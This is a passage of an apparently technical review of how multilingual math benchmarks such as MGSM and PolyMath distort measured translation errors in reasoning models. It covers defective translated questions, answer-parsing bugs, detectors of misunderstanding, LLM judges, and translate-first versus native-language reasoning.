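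A model that translates the German sentence about the orange correctly will write in its trace that an orange costs a fifth as much as a watermelon. Someone who compares the trace only with the English original will see a different relation and suspect a trace translation error. To find the fault, they need to compare the trace with the German question and the German question with the English original.

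| Test question compared with the English original | Trace compared with the test question | Likely explanation | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same meaning | Different meaning | Trace translation error | The candle that melts by 2 cm a minute |
| Different meaning | Same meaning | Defective question | The orange that costs "5 times less" |
| Different meaning | Different meaning | The model repaired the question, or made a second mistake | "Thursday" understood as Tuesday |

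The Thursday example comes from a German problem about how many miles a man walked each day. The translator wrote "Thursday" instead of "Tuesday", which strictly speaking makes the problem unsolvable. Most models worked out the intended day and answered correctly, much as QwQ-32B probably did with the ambiguous Hindi sentence about the pen pals. Defective questions can therefore go unnoticed for years.

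### Eighteen points in French

Peter and colleagues first tested 11 models in the usual way, and the results seemed to show large gaps even in high-resource languages. GPT-5 solved 97.6% of the problems in English but only 80.0% in French, a deficit of 17.6 points. The researchers then corrected the questions and, separately, improved the program that picks the final number out of a model's response. GPT-5's French score changed as follows:

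| | Original questions | Corrected questions |
|---|---|---|
| Original program | 80.0 | 88.0 |
| Improved program | 90.0 | 98.4 |

Reading the numbers correctly added 10.0 points to the French score, and correcting the questions added another 8.4. The English score also rose by 2.0 points, to 99.6%, so French now trails English by 1.2 points, or three questions.

More than half of the improvement thus did not come from how GPT-5 read the questions. The original program, from the data science site Kaggle, deletes commas, treats a full stop as a decimal point and then removes zeros from the end. This works for the English "2,000". But if a French response uses a full stop to separate thousands, the program turns "2.000" into 2 and marks a correct answer wrong.

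Bengali numerals caused a bigger error, because Google's Gemma 3 27B often gave its answers in them and the original program could not match them with the expected numbers. Improving the program, without changing any questions, raised the model's Bengali score from 45.2% to 86.4%. The first score could have led readers to conclude that the model misunderstood more than half of the Bengali problems.

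With both changes, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each score no more than 2 points higher in their best language than in their worst. Peter and colleagues published the corrected test as MGSM-Rev2 and concluded that the gap between languages effectively disappears for the strongest models.

### Wrong questions or hard ones?

Their way of finding faulty questions makes that conclusion less certain. They had several models answer every question and flagged the questions that most of the strong models failed. Gemini 2.5 Pro then retranslated the flagged questions from English and also checked that the new versions kept all the relevant facts. If the models still failed, the researchers repeated the process or reworded the English question.

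Most models might also fail a question because its Telugu is correct but difficult. The procedure would then replace it with easier Telugu, and the results would not show that the models had failed to understand the original. The strongest models' near-perfect scores are also partly a product of the procedure, since the researchers kept revising questions until models could solve them.

The changes themselves provide some evidence for this concern. Gemini 2.5 Flash classified most of them as making the wording clearer or more precise, and the next largest group as correcting wrong values or facts. Some of the unclear wording came from the English test. Peter and colleagues changed 22 of its 250 questions. In one of these, Adrien earns $40,000, which is 30% more than Lylah, and both salaries then rise by 40%. Their new salaries should total about $99,077, but the expected answer is $95,200,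 which is correct only if Lylah earns 30% less than Adrien. Others can reasonably be read in two ways. For example, "2 times more shells" could mean twice or three times as many.

The corrected questions can still be hard for a model to understand. After both changes, gpt-oss-20b solved 99.6% of the problems in English but only 81.2% in Swahili. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each solved 98.4% of the same Swahili questions, so the questions are solvable. Since gpt-oss-20b can do the mathematics, most of its errors in Swahili must come from difficulty with the language.

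The effect of the corrections differs greatly between models and languages. These are the numbers of wrong answers out of 250, using the improved program throughout:

| Model and language | Original questions | Corrected questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, German | 16 | 1 |
| GPT-5, Telugu | 17 | 1 |
| gpt-oss-20b, German | 20 | 3 |
| gpt-oss-20b, Telugu | 29 | 5 |
| gpt-oss-20b, Swahili | 58 | 47 |

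Correcting the wording of the questions removed nearly all of GPT-5's errors in German and most of gpt-oss-20b's errors in Telugu, but only about a fifth of gpt-oss-20b's errors in Swahili. In a study that sorts wrong answers by cause, defective questions therefore distort the results most when the model is strong, because a strong model makes few other errors.

### The missing spots

The clearest case of a defective question comes from another test. *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (Beesetty, 2026) tested twelve models on MGSM-Symbolic, a machine-translated set of school math problems with varied numbers. One problem is to find what percentage of 900 puppies have spots. In the English version, each of Ibrahim's dogs has "13 puppies with spots", which makes 702 spotted puppies. Another 99 have spots, so the answer is 801/900 = 89%.

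The Bengali and Chinese versions leave out "with spots". Ibrahim's 702 puppies still count towards the total, but readers have no way to know that they are spotted. The correct answer to the question as written is 99/900 = 11%.

The test includes two versions of this problem, and all twelve models scored zero on both in Bengali and Chinese. Even Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which solved more than two-thirds of the test overall, got no credit on either. Four responses broke off in mid-sentence. In all the others, the models reasoned at length and reached the answer that the text supports.

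A judge that relies on the expected answer can easily blame the model for a fault in the question. Claude Sonnet 5, acting as the judge, reported that the model had identified a necessary part of the problem and then dropped or misused it in 27 of 32 Bengali and Chinese responses, but native speakers rarely agreed. One native speaker noted that the model had counted Ibrahim's puppies as unspotted because the question did not mention spots. The error looks the same as the one in the Swahili problem about the bad orange, but there the question included the condition and Qwen3-4B ignored it.

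Beesetty found other defects in the same test:

- In an English problem, eight apartments are vacant in each of five complexes, which makes 40. The Chinese version says that every apartment is vacant, which makes 500.
- Two Thai problems leave out the words "than the other N combined", so that a comparison has nothing to compare with.
- A Chinese problem about a bank of fog states a rate twice, which does no harm.

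Comparing the numbers in different language versions exposes the first of these defects but not the missing spots, because every number is still there.

The puppy problem also suggests that models agreeing on a wrong answer is a better sign of a faulty translation than failure alone. Nearly all the models gave the same wrong answer, and that answer follows from the text. If they had struggled with a difficult sentence, their answers would probably have varied more. Peter and colleagues flagged questions that most strong models failed, whether or not the wrong answers matched. Agreement still doesn't prove that the translation is at fault, since several models could misread the same idiom in the same way.

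### What PolyMath took over from MGSM

These defects matter for the studies of trace errors because several of those studies use PolyMath's easiest level. *PolyMath* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) took all 125 questions at this level from MGSM, along with their translations, and added translations for four more languages from another multilingual test, P-MMEval. PolyMath appeared in April 2025, seven months before MGSM-Rev2, so it contains the uncorrected versions.

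Kang and colleagues tested their models on this level in nine languages besides English. The questions in seven of these (German, Spanish, Japanese, Thai, Bengali, Swahili and Telugu) therefore come directly from the uncorrected MGSM, and by elimination the Arabic and Korean questions come from P-MMEval.

Hämmerl, Dementieva and colleagues found translation errors in PolyMath while extending it to 18 more languages (*PLURAMATH*, 2026). *Discovered Problems in PolyMath Dataset*, a post by dardem on the site that hosts the test, includes a German problem that mentions "35 weeks per week" instead of 35 hours, another German problem that has no solution, and a Spanish one that makes no sense.

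A Russian problem on the list asks for an employee's salary after three years of raises but leaves out the word "annual". The expected answer is $9,360 a year, but the question gives the starting salary by the month, so $780 a month is an equally good answer to the Russian text. Peter and colleagues list the English version as ambiguous because it does not make clear whether the employee gets three raises or four.

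Audits can also introduce errors. Hämmerl and colleagues propose changing the expected answer to one of the English questions from 348 to 195. The question describes 60 dogs, twice as many cats, and 12 fewer rabbits than dogs and cats combined. That makes 60 + 120 + 168 = 348 pets, so the original answer was right.

PolyMath's harder levels went through a more careful process. GPT-4o translated the questions, and language experts corrected the translations. They found content errors in 15.2% of the Swahili translations at the medium level and 20.0% at the high level. A test that relies on machine translation without such a check could contain many more defects than MGSM, although newer translation models may do better than GPT-4o. The experts also missed at least one error, since the Spanish entry for one high-level problem contains the Vietnamese version.

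### Two English versions of the same question

Kang and colleagues count a question as an understanding failure when the model fails it without the reference translation and succeeds with it. A defective question can easily meet that definition, because the reference translation corrects the defect. Some of the gain from the reference translation may therefore come from correcting defective questions rather than from preventing misreadings of sound ones.

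A second experiment in the same study helps to separate the two causes. GPT-4.1 translated the test's version of each question into English, and the researchers put this translation at the start of the trace instead. A faithful translation of a defective question keeps the defect, so the orange would still cost "5 times less".

The table shows Qwen3-4B's scores at PolyMath's low level for the seven languages from MGSM. The last column is a separate estimate of the defects' effect on scores. It shows the average number of points that correcting the MGSM questions added to the scores of Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, minus the 2 points that the corrections added in English.

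| Language | No translation | Machine translation | Reference translation | Reference minus machine | Effect of correcting MGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 88.0 | 88.3 | 89.6 | 1.3 | 4.2 |
| Spanish | 93.9 | 93.3 | 94.7 | 1.4 | 2.6 |
| Thai | 85.1 | 89.6 | 92.0 | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| Swahili | 29.3 | 85.3 | 88.0 | 2.7 | 2.0 |
| Japanese | 85.3 | 87.5 | 91.5 | 4.0 | 6.4 |
| Bengali | 83.2 | 90.4 | 94.4 | 4.0 | 3.8 |
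| Telugu | 69.9 | 80.5 | 87.7 | 7.2 | 4.4 |

In Swahili, GPT-4.1's machine translation raised Qwen3-4B's score by 56.0 points, compared with 58.7 for the reference translation. GPT-4.1 worked only from the Swahili text, including its defects, so the text must have contained nearly all the information needed to solve these problems, which Qwen3-4B failed to extract.

GPT-4.1 may have repaired some defects while translating, either from the context or because it had memorized the English problems, which have been public since 2021. The machine translation would then bypass those defects too. But Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 solved about 95% of the uncorrected Swahili questions in MGSM, so defects can explain at most a few of the 56 points.

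The result for Telugu is less clear. The machine translation added 10.6 points and the reference translation 17.8. The difference of 7.2 points, or nine questions, could come from defects in the Telugu questions that GPT-4.1 translated faithfully, or from GPT-4.1 misreading the Telugu. The estimate from MGSM suggests that defects account for a little over half of the difference. If defects accounted for all of it, misunderstanding by Qwen3-4B would explain about 41% of its Telugu gap instead of 68%. The same calculation for Swahili lowers the share only from 87% to 83%.

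The smaller differences in the table mean little on their own. One question is worth 0.8 points, and even in English, where there is nothing to translate, scores on the two versions differ by 0.8 points. For gpt-oss-20b, they differ by 1.8 points in English, nearly as much as the 2.4 points in Swahili. The comparison also cannot identify which questions are defective, so someone still has to read them.

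### Why the reference translation helps so little in German

In the German row, the reference translation added only 1.6 points to Qwen3-4B's score. This is odd, because that translation supplies the correct problem, and correcting the German questions removed nearly all of GPT-5's errors.

The German question stays in the prompt. It may distract the model, and when it contradicts the English version, the model may solve the German problem instead of the English one. The remaining 5.6-point gap to the English score fits this explanation, since correcting the German questions raised the scores of both GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro by about 6 points.

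Bengali fits less well. Correcting its questions helped the two strong models about as much as correcting the German ones did, but with the reference translation Qwen3-4B comes within a point of its English score. The model may rely more on the original wording when it reads the language well. Repeating the experiment without the German question in the prompt would test this guess.

Much of Kang and Kim's count of misunderstood questions is based on the same 125 questions. In that count, gpt-oss-120b misunderstood 4.7% of the questions, a rate about as large as the effect of the defects in several languages. Defective questions would inflate the count if the judge, GPT-5.5, compared the model's reading with the English original, because a faithful reading of a defective translation would then look like a misunderstanding. Qwen3-4B misunderstood 28.6% of the questions, and defects could account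 for only a small part of that.

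## How can a mistranslation be detected in a single answer?

Someone who gets one answer to a Swahili question seldom has a reference translation and often does not know whether the answer is right. Any warning of a mistranslation has to come from the question, the reasoning trace or the model's internal calculations. Kang and colleagues tested seven ways to detect understanding failures in Qwen3-4B and gpt-oss-20b. An alarm from any of them means that the model probably misread something, but it does not show which phrase.

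### Seven detectors

Two of the detectors use a language model to judge whether the reasoning model understood the problem. In one, GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, reads the problem and the trace and makes this judgment without solving the problem. In the other, called self-reflection, the reasoning model judges itself. The researchers reopen its finished trace and add an instruction to answer "yes" only if it is fully confident that it understood.

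Three other detectors use probabilities. At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Kang and colleagues take the 20 most likely tokens, with probabilities *p*₁ to *p*₂₀, and define the model's confidence at that step as

*c* = −(log *p*₁ + … + log *p*₂₀) / 20

*c* is high when the model gives one token nearly all the probability, because the other 19 then have tiny probabilities, whose logarithms are large negative numbers, and it is low when many tokens are about equally likely. One detector averages *c* over the whole trace, another takes its lowest value, and both flag the trace when the result falls below a threshold. Input likelihood instead uses the probabilities that the model assigns to the tokens of the question, which should be low in a language it handles poorly.

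The last two detectors are trained on labelled examples. One is mmBERT, a text classifier with 307 million parameters, trained on text in more than 1,800 languages. Kang and colleagues fine-tuned it to predict an understanding failure from a question and its trace. The other is a probe, a small neural network that reads the reasoning model's hidden state, the list of numbers that model's last layer produces at the final token of the trace. For PolyMath's low level, the labelled examples came from the MGSM questions that PolyMath left out.

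Ordinary accuracy would be a poor measure, because a detector that never raised an alarm would be right about 87% of the time for Qwen3-4B. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures that the detector catches and the share of understood questions that it lets pass. Guessing scores 50%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of alarms that are correct) and recall (the share of failures caught). PR-AUC summarises precision and recall over all thresholds, so it does not apply to detectors that only output yes or no. A useless detector's PR-AUC is about equal to the share of failures, which is 13% for Qwen3-4B and 7% for gpt-oss-20b.

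These are the scores at PolyMath's low level, in percent:

| Detector | Qwen3-4B: balanced accuracy | F1 | PR-AUC | gpt-oss-20b: balanced accuracy | F1 | PR-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess based on the language | 66.2 | 41.0 | – | 53.4 | 12.0 | – |
| Self-reflection | 61.6 | 36.7 | – | 50.7 | 2.6 | – |
| GPT-4.1-mini as judge | 71.7 | 55.7 | – | 51.9 | 7.8 | – |
| Input likelihood | 64.9 | 39.8 | 32.8 | 57.3 | 16.3 | 12.1 |
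| Minimum confidence | 71.4 | 42.4 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 24.4 | 17.1 |
| Average confidence | 77.8 | 50.7 | 54.3 | 70.1 | 24.7 | 18.6 |
| mmBERT | 85.2 | 65.9 | 72.6 | 66.2 | 34.8 | 31.7 |
| Probe | 85.5 | 63.7 | 75.7 | 75.4 | 34.5 | 30.3 |

The top row shows a random guess that raises alarms at each language's known failure rate. For Qwen3-4B, this guess does better than self-reflection and input likelihood, so a user would learn more from knowing the language than from either detector.

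The scores and the share of failures imply approximate rates for each detector. The probe caught about 83% of Qwen3-4B's failures, and about half of its alarms were correct. GPT-4.1-mini caught just under half of those failures, but about 70% of its alarms were correct. For gpt-oss-20b, GPT-4.1-mini caught only about 4% of the failures, and self-reflection caught about 1%. Apparently, a model that answers confidently after a doubtful reasoning trace also answers confidently when asked whether it understood.

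Detection was harder on the science and engineering questions of MMLU-ProX-Lite. For Qwen3-4B, the probe's balanced accuracy fell to 77.3%, with an F1 of 44.5 and a PR-AUC of 42.6. mmBERT's balanced accuracy fell to 59.7%, lower than the 64.4% achieved using average confidence. For gpt-oss-20b, minimum confidence had the highest balanced accuracy, at 63.8%. The probe reached 60.1%, with an F1 of 26.0 and a PR-AUC of 20.6.

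The probe adds less than a hundredth of a second per question. But six of the seven detectors need the raw trace or the model's internal numbers from it, so outsiders cannot use them on Claude or GPT-6. The seventh, input likelihood, is one of the weakest.

### Rare failures and false alarms

A detector can have a high balanced accuracy and still be wrong most of the time it raises an alarm. To illustrate this, imagine a detector that catches 80% of failures and raises a false alarm for 10% of the questions that the model understood. Its balanced accuracy is always 85%, but its precision depends on how common failures are:

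| Failures per 1,000 questions | Correct alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 400 | 50 | 89% |
| 130 | 104 | 87 | 54% |
| 70 | 56 | 93 | 38% |
| 10 | 8 | 99 | 7% |

The numbers are invented, but the second and third rows have about the same share of failures as Qwen3-4B and gpt-oss-20b. Failures are rarer in gpt-oss-20b, which accounts for about half of the difference in the probe's F1 between the two models. If the probe had separated failures from successes as well for gpt-oss-20b as it did for Qwen3-4B, its F1 would still have fallen from 64 to about 50. It actually fell to about 35 because the probe also separated them less well. The probe caught roughly 69% of gpt-oss-20b's failures, but only about 23% of its alarms were correct.

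As models improve and misunderstand fewer questions, a larger share of the alarms from a detector of the same quality will be false. For a strong model answering in German, nearly every alarm could be false.

### Detecting the failure or the language

A detector can also score well by recognising a difficult language. Qwen3-4B failed to understand at least two-thirds of the Swahili questions used to test its detectors, so flagging every Swahili question would give an F1 of at least 80. The probe scored 81.7 and mmBERT 82.7, which is hardly better.

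Telugu is a better test because Qwen3-4B understands most of the questions. Flagging every question would give an F1 of roughly 35, while the probe reached 61.8 and mmBERT 67.4, so both evidently detect something about individual questions. German and Korean had so few failures that the scores vary greatly between runs. For example, the probe's German F1 was 36 with a standard deviation of 20.

Kang and colleagues also tested the detectors for Qwen3-4B on three languages that were not in the training examples. The table gives F1 scores, first for PolyMath's low level and then for MMLU-ProX-Lite.

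| Detector | French | Marathi | Wolof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 17.9 / 31.3 | 0.0 / 37.3 | 33.5 / 51.9 |
| GPT-4.1-mini as judge | 0.0 / 4.7 | 15.3 / 4.9 | 40.4 / 13.5 |
| mmBERT | 26.2 / 4.8 | 38.7 / 15.6 | 86.1 / 63.6 |
| Probe | 9.5 / 44.2 | 25.0 / 35.2 | 76.8 / 70.5 |

They conclude that the two trained detectors consistently do better than the others in new languages. That is true in Wolof, a West African language, where failures are probably so common that frequent alarms are mostly right. In French and Marathi, average confidence beats one of the trained detectors in three of the four comparisons, though the differences are often smaller than the variation between runs.

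Detecting a misreading early would save the computation needed to finish a trace based on it. When Kang and colleagues trained the probe and mmBERT on shortened traces, both did about as well with the first 4,096 tokens as with the whole trace. But Qwen3-4B wrote fewer than 2,600 tokens per question on average at this level, so many traces must have ended before the cutoff. A cutoff of 512 tokens is a better test of early detection. With that cutoff, the probe flagged 78% of the Swahili questions and 28% of the Telugu ones, compared with 86% and 38% after the whole trace. The signs of a misreading therefore seem to appear early, as expected if the model has difficulty translating the question.

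### What the labels measure

All these scores depend on labels that come from two attempts at each question, one ordinary and one with the reference translation. A question counts as an understanding failure if only the attempt with the reference translation succeeds. If the ordinary attempt succeeds, the question counts as understood, even if the model misread something and reached the right answer by luck. Kang and colleagues leave out questions that the model fails both times, which removes about 7% of Qwen3-4B's questions at PolyMath's low level and 19% on MMLU-ProX-Lite. The model may have misread some of these too, and a detector in everyday use would have to handle such questions.

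Chance can also produce the label "understanding failure". If the model solves some difficult questions half the time, with or without the translation, it will fail the first attempt and succeed on the second for about a quarter of them. Another quarter are excluded because both attempts fail, so about a third of the remaining questions get the label even though the translation made no difference. This can only happen with questions the model sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong, so a detector trained on these examples may learn to recognise difficulty in general.

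Kang and Kim found signs of this when they used such a probe with Qwen3-8B on PolyMath's high level. It flagged 63.5% of the English questions for translation, although they needed none. In the earlier study, the probe for Qwen3-4B flagged only 1.6% of the English questions at the low level and 5.2% on MMLU-ProX-Lite. Difficulty may not be the only reason for the increase. Kang and Kim limited the model's output to 12,288 tokens, compared with 32,768 before, and the last token of a trace cut off in mid-calculation may be unusual input for a probe.

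Kang and Kim also compared the probe's decisions with their stricter label, which is based on eight attempts. They used macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for "needs translation" and "does not need it", so these figures are not comparable with those above. For Qwen3-4B, the probe's score fell from 79.3 at the low level to 58.2 at the high level. Asking the model whether the question had been understandable scored 41.1 at the low level. They acknowledge that even labels based on eight attempts may be sensitive to chance.

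### Comparing the numbers

Comparing the question with the model's English restatement doesn't require these labels, and it can also show where the meaning changed. The simplest method is to list the numbers in both texts and look for differences. Beesetty did this with versions of test questions in different languages, but a program could compare a question with its restatement in the same way.

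Comparing numbers misses any error that doesn't change them, such as the missing spots in the puppy problem. Of the five examples from the traces, it could catch only the missing bad orange.

Comparing numbers also raises false alarms. Beesetty's program reported differences where a Bengali text used Bengali digits and where Japanese fractions came out as separate numbers. Converting the digits first would solve the Bengali problem, but large units are harder. A Chinese text may give 350 billion as 3,500 *yi*. A simple comparison would reject the correct translation, "350 billion", because 350 doesn't match 3,500, but would accept the wrong translation, "3,500 billion".

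Beesetty tried to find missing words without knowing the language by comparing how much of the text each sentence takes up and by counting the most repeated word. Neither method worked, because Thai does not mark the ends of sentences, and in languages with many word endings the same word appears in different forms. Both methods were therefore as likely to flag good translations as damaged ones.

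To check a reasoning trace, the program must also find the part that restates the question. The numbers 4, 60 and 240 in the candle trace come from the model's calculations and are not mistranslations. A model that translates one clause at a time may never write the whole question in English.

### Translating back and scoring the translation

Back-translation tests the words as well as the numbers. A translation system puts the model's English restatement back into Swahili, and a judge compares the result with the original question. Skorobogat and colleagues note that this requires no reference translation, and that the judge in their own test needs to read only English, because their texts start and end in English. With a Swahili question, the judge compares two Swahili texts, so it has to be good at Swahili. Alternatively, a second system can translate the question into English, and the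 judge can compare that translation with the restatement. If the two differ, though, either one could be wrong.

A good match after back-translation does not prove that the English was right. In the physics question about electrons, the Swahili for "wave function" was *kazi ya mawimbi*. A model could translate this literally as "work of the waves", and a literal translation back would restore the original Swahili exactly. A correct English translation can also produce a poor match if the back-translation introduces an error.

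Skorobogat and colleagues tested how much such problems matter with 480 deliberately difficult translations, involving features such as idioms, ambiguous words and awkward syntax. The models ranked similarly to how they had in the main test, with correlations between 0.78 and 0.96 depending on the type of text. Back-translation can therefore rank models reliably, but this doesn't show that it can reliably detect a mistranslation in one sentence of one trace.

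In translation quality estimation, a program or language model reads the original and the translation and scores the translation, without translating it back or seeing a reference translation. Kang and colleagues used similar scores to compare languages, but averages over many ordinary sentences cannot show whether a score would identify a bad translation of a particular word problem.

A score for overall quality also gives too little weight to a single mistranslated word that makes the answer wrong. Skorobogat and colleagues deduct 1 point for a minor error, 5 for a major error that alters the meaning, and 25 for a complete loss of meaning. Translating "every hour" as "every minute" could count as one major error. The text would score 95, far above the usual pass mark of 80, even though the answer would be 60 times too large. Translating "candle" as "matchstick" could lose the same 5 points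 without affecting the answer.

Users can do a simple version of these checks by asking the model how it understood the question. If the model restates the question in Swahili, it may just repeat the original wording, including the words it misunderstood. Asking what each number refers to would probably reveal more, because many of the errors in the printed traces are about what a number refers to.

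### Language models as judges

A language model can check for changes of meaning that a comparison of numbers would miss, but its verdict depends heavily on what it is asked. Studies of wrong answers have given their judges quite different instructions. GPT-4o-mini was asked to look for anything mistranslated or left out, while GPT-5.5 was asked to count a misunderstanding only if it affected the solution. The two could therefore give different verdicts on a mistranslation that didn't affect the solution.

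The most detailed test of how instructions affect a judge comes from Beesetty, although the judge was looking for "Compositional Collapse" rather than mistranslation. In Compositional Collapse, a model notices a necessary part of the problem and then drops or misuses it. Claude Sonnet 5 judged answers to school mathematics problems, and native speakers of 11 languages checked 179 of the answers. They agreed almost perfectly with Claude on whether an answer was correct (kappa 0.932), but hardly better than chance on whether a wrong answer showed Compositional Collapse (kappa 0.093).

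To check whether the label was too vague, Beesetty had a second group of native speakers assess the 142 wrong answers. The two groups agreed with a kappa of 0.659 on the 121 answers that the second group did not mark as unclear, so people could apply the label fairly consistently. When Claude Sonnet 5 was then given the same instructions as the people, its kappa with the second group rose from 0.147 for its original verdicts to 0.636 on the same answers.

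Claude's original instructions differed from those given to people in four ways. They covered parts of the problem that the model had invented as well as parts it had noticed, asked for evidence of several kinds of failure in every answer, gave no example, and told Claude to judge against the expected answer. Beesetty cannot show which difference mattered most. Both groups of people saw the same example, which may have increased their agreement.

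A second language model is a poor substitute for these human checks. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, given the original instructions, agreed more with Claude (0.333) than with either group of people (0.064 and 0.090). Two models can thus misread the task in the same way, and their agreement would make the results look more reliable than they are.

If a judge must choose one cause for each error, the choice can also depend on the order in which causes are checked. Claude found evidence for more than one type of failure in half of the 1,546 wrong answers, and the program assigned whichever of those types it checked first. The share of wrong answers labeled Compositional Collapse ranged from 26% to 76% depending on the order. A trace with both a mistranslated condition and a faulty calculation would have the same problem.

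Repeating the judgement helps with random errors but not with a judge that is consistently too strict. Bao and Carpuat had GPT-5.2 read each translation trace five times and kept only the errors it reported at least three times. The bilingual annotators still confirmed only half of its reports for Spanish. The judge had flagged reasonable word choices and ambiguities already in the English, such as whether "garage" meant a workshop. Most of the Spanish translations were good, so false alarms made up a larger share of the reports. The annotators checked only the reported errors, so the number the judge missed is unknown.

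DATG, a method by Zhang and colleagues, searches for missing intermediate results. It can show where the reasoning went wrong, but not whether a translation caused the error. Zhang and colleagues advise against using it routinely.

### A procedure for measuring mistranslation

The weaknesses of these methods suggest a way to measure trace translation errors more reliably:

1. Native speakers compare each test question with the English original and remove the defective ones, so that nobody blames the model for faults in the test.
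2. The model attempts every question several times with the reference translation and several times without it. With eight attempts of each kind and a required gain of four correct answers, a question that it solves half the time either way would pass by chance only about 4% of the time, compared with 14% under the rule that Kang and Kim use. English questions go through the same process, and any failures found there show how much noise remains.
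3. Two native speakers independently look for changes of meaning in the traces. They examine correct as well as wrong answers, without knowing which are which, and can mark a case as unclear. For each change, they note the original phrase, its English version and whether the solution uses it. A trace can have more than one fault.
4. A language model may then label a larger sample, using the same instructions as the people. The comparison between them has to include the languages that the tested model handles worst. Beesetty's first six languages showed almost no difference between the judge's and the speakers' overall rates of Compositional Collapse, because the reviews that arrived first were for languages in which the models did well.
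5. To test whether a mistranslated phrase caused the wrong answer, researchers correct only that phrase and let the model continue from there several times. They also continue from the unchanged trace and from one with a harmless rewording at the same place. If only the correction makes the right answer more common, the phrase was at least part of the cause.
6. The results give the number of errors in each language, both as a share of wrong answers and as a rate over all questions. Any automatic detector is tested on questions with the usual share of failures, since a sample with equal numbers of failures and successes would make its precision look too high.

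## Does translating first, or reasoning in the original language, prevent the errors?

When a model often misreads a language, developers can make it reason in that language, give the question to a better translator, or train the model to read it better. Reasoning in the original language looks the most direct because it removes the translation step.

### Reasoning in the question's language

Skipping translation into English usually causes more errors than it prevents. *MGSM-Pro* (2026) tested two models on 1,240 mathematics problems in each language (five versions each of 248 questions). On average, the models solved fewer problems when told to reason in the language of the question than in English. The drop was not significant in Twi, a Ghanaian language, probably because both models did badly in Twi either way.

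The loss is larger on problems that need long reasoning traces. Barua and colleagues gave AIME competition problems to a 32-billion-parameter model trained on R1's output. Reasoning in the language of the question instead of English lowered its accuracy by 28.8% on average. In all nine languages, the model then did no better than its 7-billion-parameter version did on the English problems. In Marathi, Telugu and Swahili, models of every size scored close to zero.

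Barua and colleagues counted a correct answer as wrong if less than 90% of the text was in the required language, but this strict marking probably explains little of the loss. Another of their models, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, often started in French and drifted into English, but even those answers were right only 15.6% of the time. When it reasoned in English from the start, it solved 38.0% of the French problems.

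Training can recover some of the lost accuracy. Barua and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B-Base on 20,000 English reasoning traces. The resulting model solved about 3% of the Telugu AIME problems when reasoning in Telugu, while a version trained on 1,000 traces translated into Telugu solved 15.3%. But the first model solved 34.0% of the same problems when it reasoned in English, so training on the translated traces recovered less than half of the lost accuracy.

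Such training can also take a lot of computing time. *Native Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Low-Resource Southeast Asian Languages* (2026) describes training three small models on 70,000 mathematics questions while a separate 27-billion-parameter model translated the reasoning traces. The process took 384 to 625 GPU-hours per model.

A model still has to understand Swahili to reason in it. In the error counts for Latvian, misreadings made up the same share of failures whichever language the model reasoned in.

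### Where the original language does better

The 32-billion-parameter model did better in Chinese and French than in English on MMLU-ProX, where questions take a quarter to half as many reasoning tokens as AIME problems. Barua and colleagues think the length of the trace explains the difference, because the model can reason well in French over short traces but has trouble doing so over long ones. MMLU-ProX also tests different knowledge from AIME, so length may not be the only cause.

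The best language can also vary from question to question. *x1* (2026) reports that Qwen3-4B solved some MGSM problems in another language after failing them in English, though some of these successes may be luck. The paper also introduces models that choose a language for each question.

The advantage of English also depends on training. *GRPO Beyond English* (2026) rewarded some models for reasoning in English and others for reasoning in the language of the prompt. The models rewarded for English generally did better. Their average advantage was smaller across the paper's broader set of tests, but it remained large for particular models and languages.

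In *CulturALL* (2026), a test of tasks tied to particular cultures, accuracy was 36.40% with English translations of the questions, 8.08% lower than with the originals. This supports keeping cultural questions in their original language but does not show that the model should also reason in that language. Jinnai trained a model to reason in Japanese, and it did worse on Japanese cultural tests than the baseline models. On mathematics, science and programming, it at best matched strong models that reasoned in English.

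*MET* (2026), a study of moral reasoning, found that telling a model to reason in the user's language lowered its score by 2.17 points on average. After training, the model reasoned in that language about 90% of the time and scored 1.23 points above the original model. The training also taught it moral reasoning, so the gain doesn't show that the change of language helped.

The researchers wanted models to reason in the user's language mainly so that users could check the reasoning. This also matters for mistranslations, because a Swahili speaker who knows no English could spot a wrong condition in a Swahili trace, but only if the developer shows the trace. Mixing languages may be a compromise. *Pushing on Multilingual Reasoning Models with Language-Mixed Chain-of-Thought* describes a method that switches between English and Korean, aiming to keep the strength of English reasoning while limiting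 translation errors.

### Translating every question

Asking the model to translate the question before solving it helps little if the model translates badly. In *TAPO*, Huang, Lai and colleagues (2026) tested this on MGSM with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small model without long reasoning traces. The model did only marginally better when it translated first than when it reasoned in English straight away. Translations by Gemini 2.5 Flash, a much stronger model, helped far more.

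Kang and colleagues put GPT-4.1's translation of every question at the start of the reasoning trace, which raised Qwen3-4B's average score on PolyMath's low level from 81.1% to 89.4%. Using the test's own English version instead raised the score to 91.9%, so GPT-4.1's translations achieved about three-quarters of that gain.

Most of the improvement came from Swahili and Telugu. The German and Spanish scores hardly changed, so translating questions from those languages has little benefit.

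Selective Translation avoids most of these errors. The model first completes a reasoning trace without a translation, and a detector then checks whether it misunderstood the question. If so, the model starts again with GPT-4.1's translation. On PolyMath's low level, this method scored 88.0%, achieving 83% of the gain from translating every question while translating 19.3% of them. On the science and engineering questions of MMLU-ProX-Lite, it raised the score from 72.7% to 74.3%, which is 42% of the gain from full translation, which scored 76.5%.

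The published scores allow a comparison between the detector and a much simpler rule, which is to translate all the Swahili and Telugu questions and no others. This rule would translate a fifth of the questions and give an average score of 87.8% on PolyMath's low level and 74.9% on MMLU-ProX-Lite. Selective Translation does slightly better on the first test and slightly worse on the second. The rule also avoids generating a full reasoning trace and then discarding it. But the developer must already know which languages the model understands poorly, which is harder with hundreds of languages than with ten.

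### Teaching a model to ask for a translation

Kang and Kim combined the detector and the model in a method called LUAR (Language Understanding Boundary-aware Reinforcement Learning), released in June 2026. LUAR trains the model to request a translation partway through its trace. The model writes that parts of the question are hard to understand and puts the question between two markers. A program sends the question to a translator and adds the English version to the trace, and the model continues from there.

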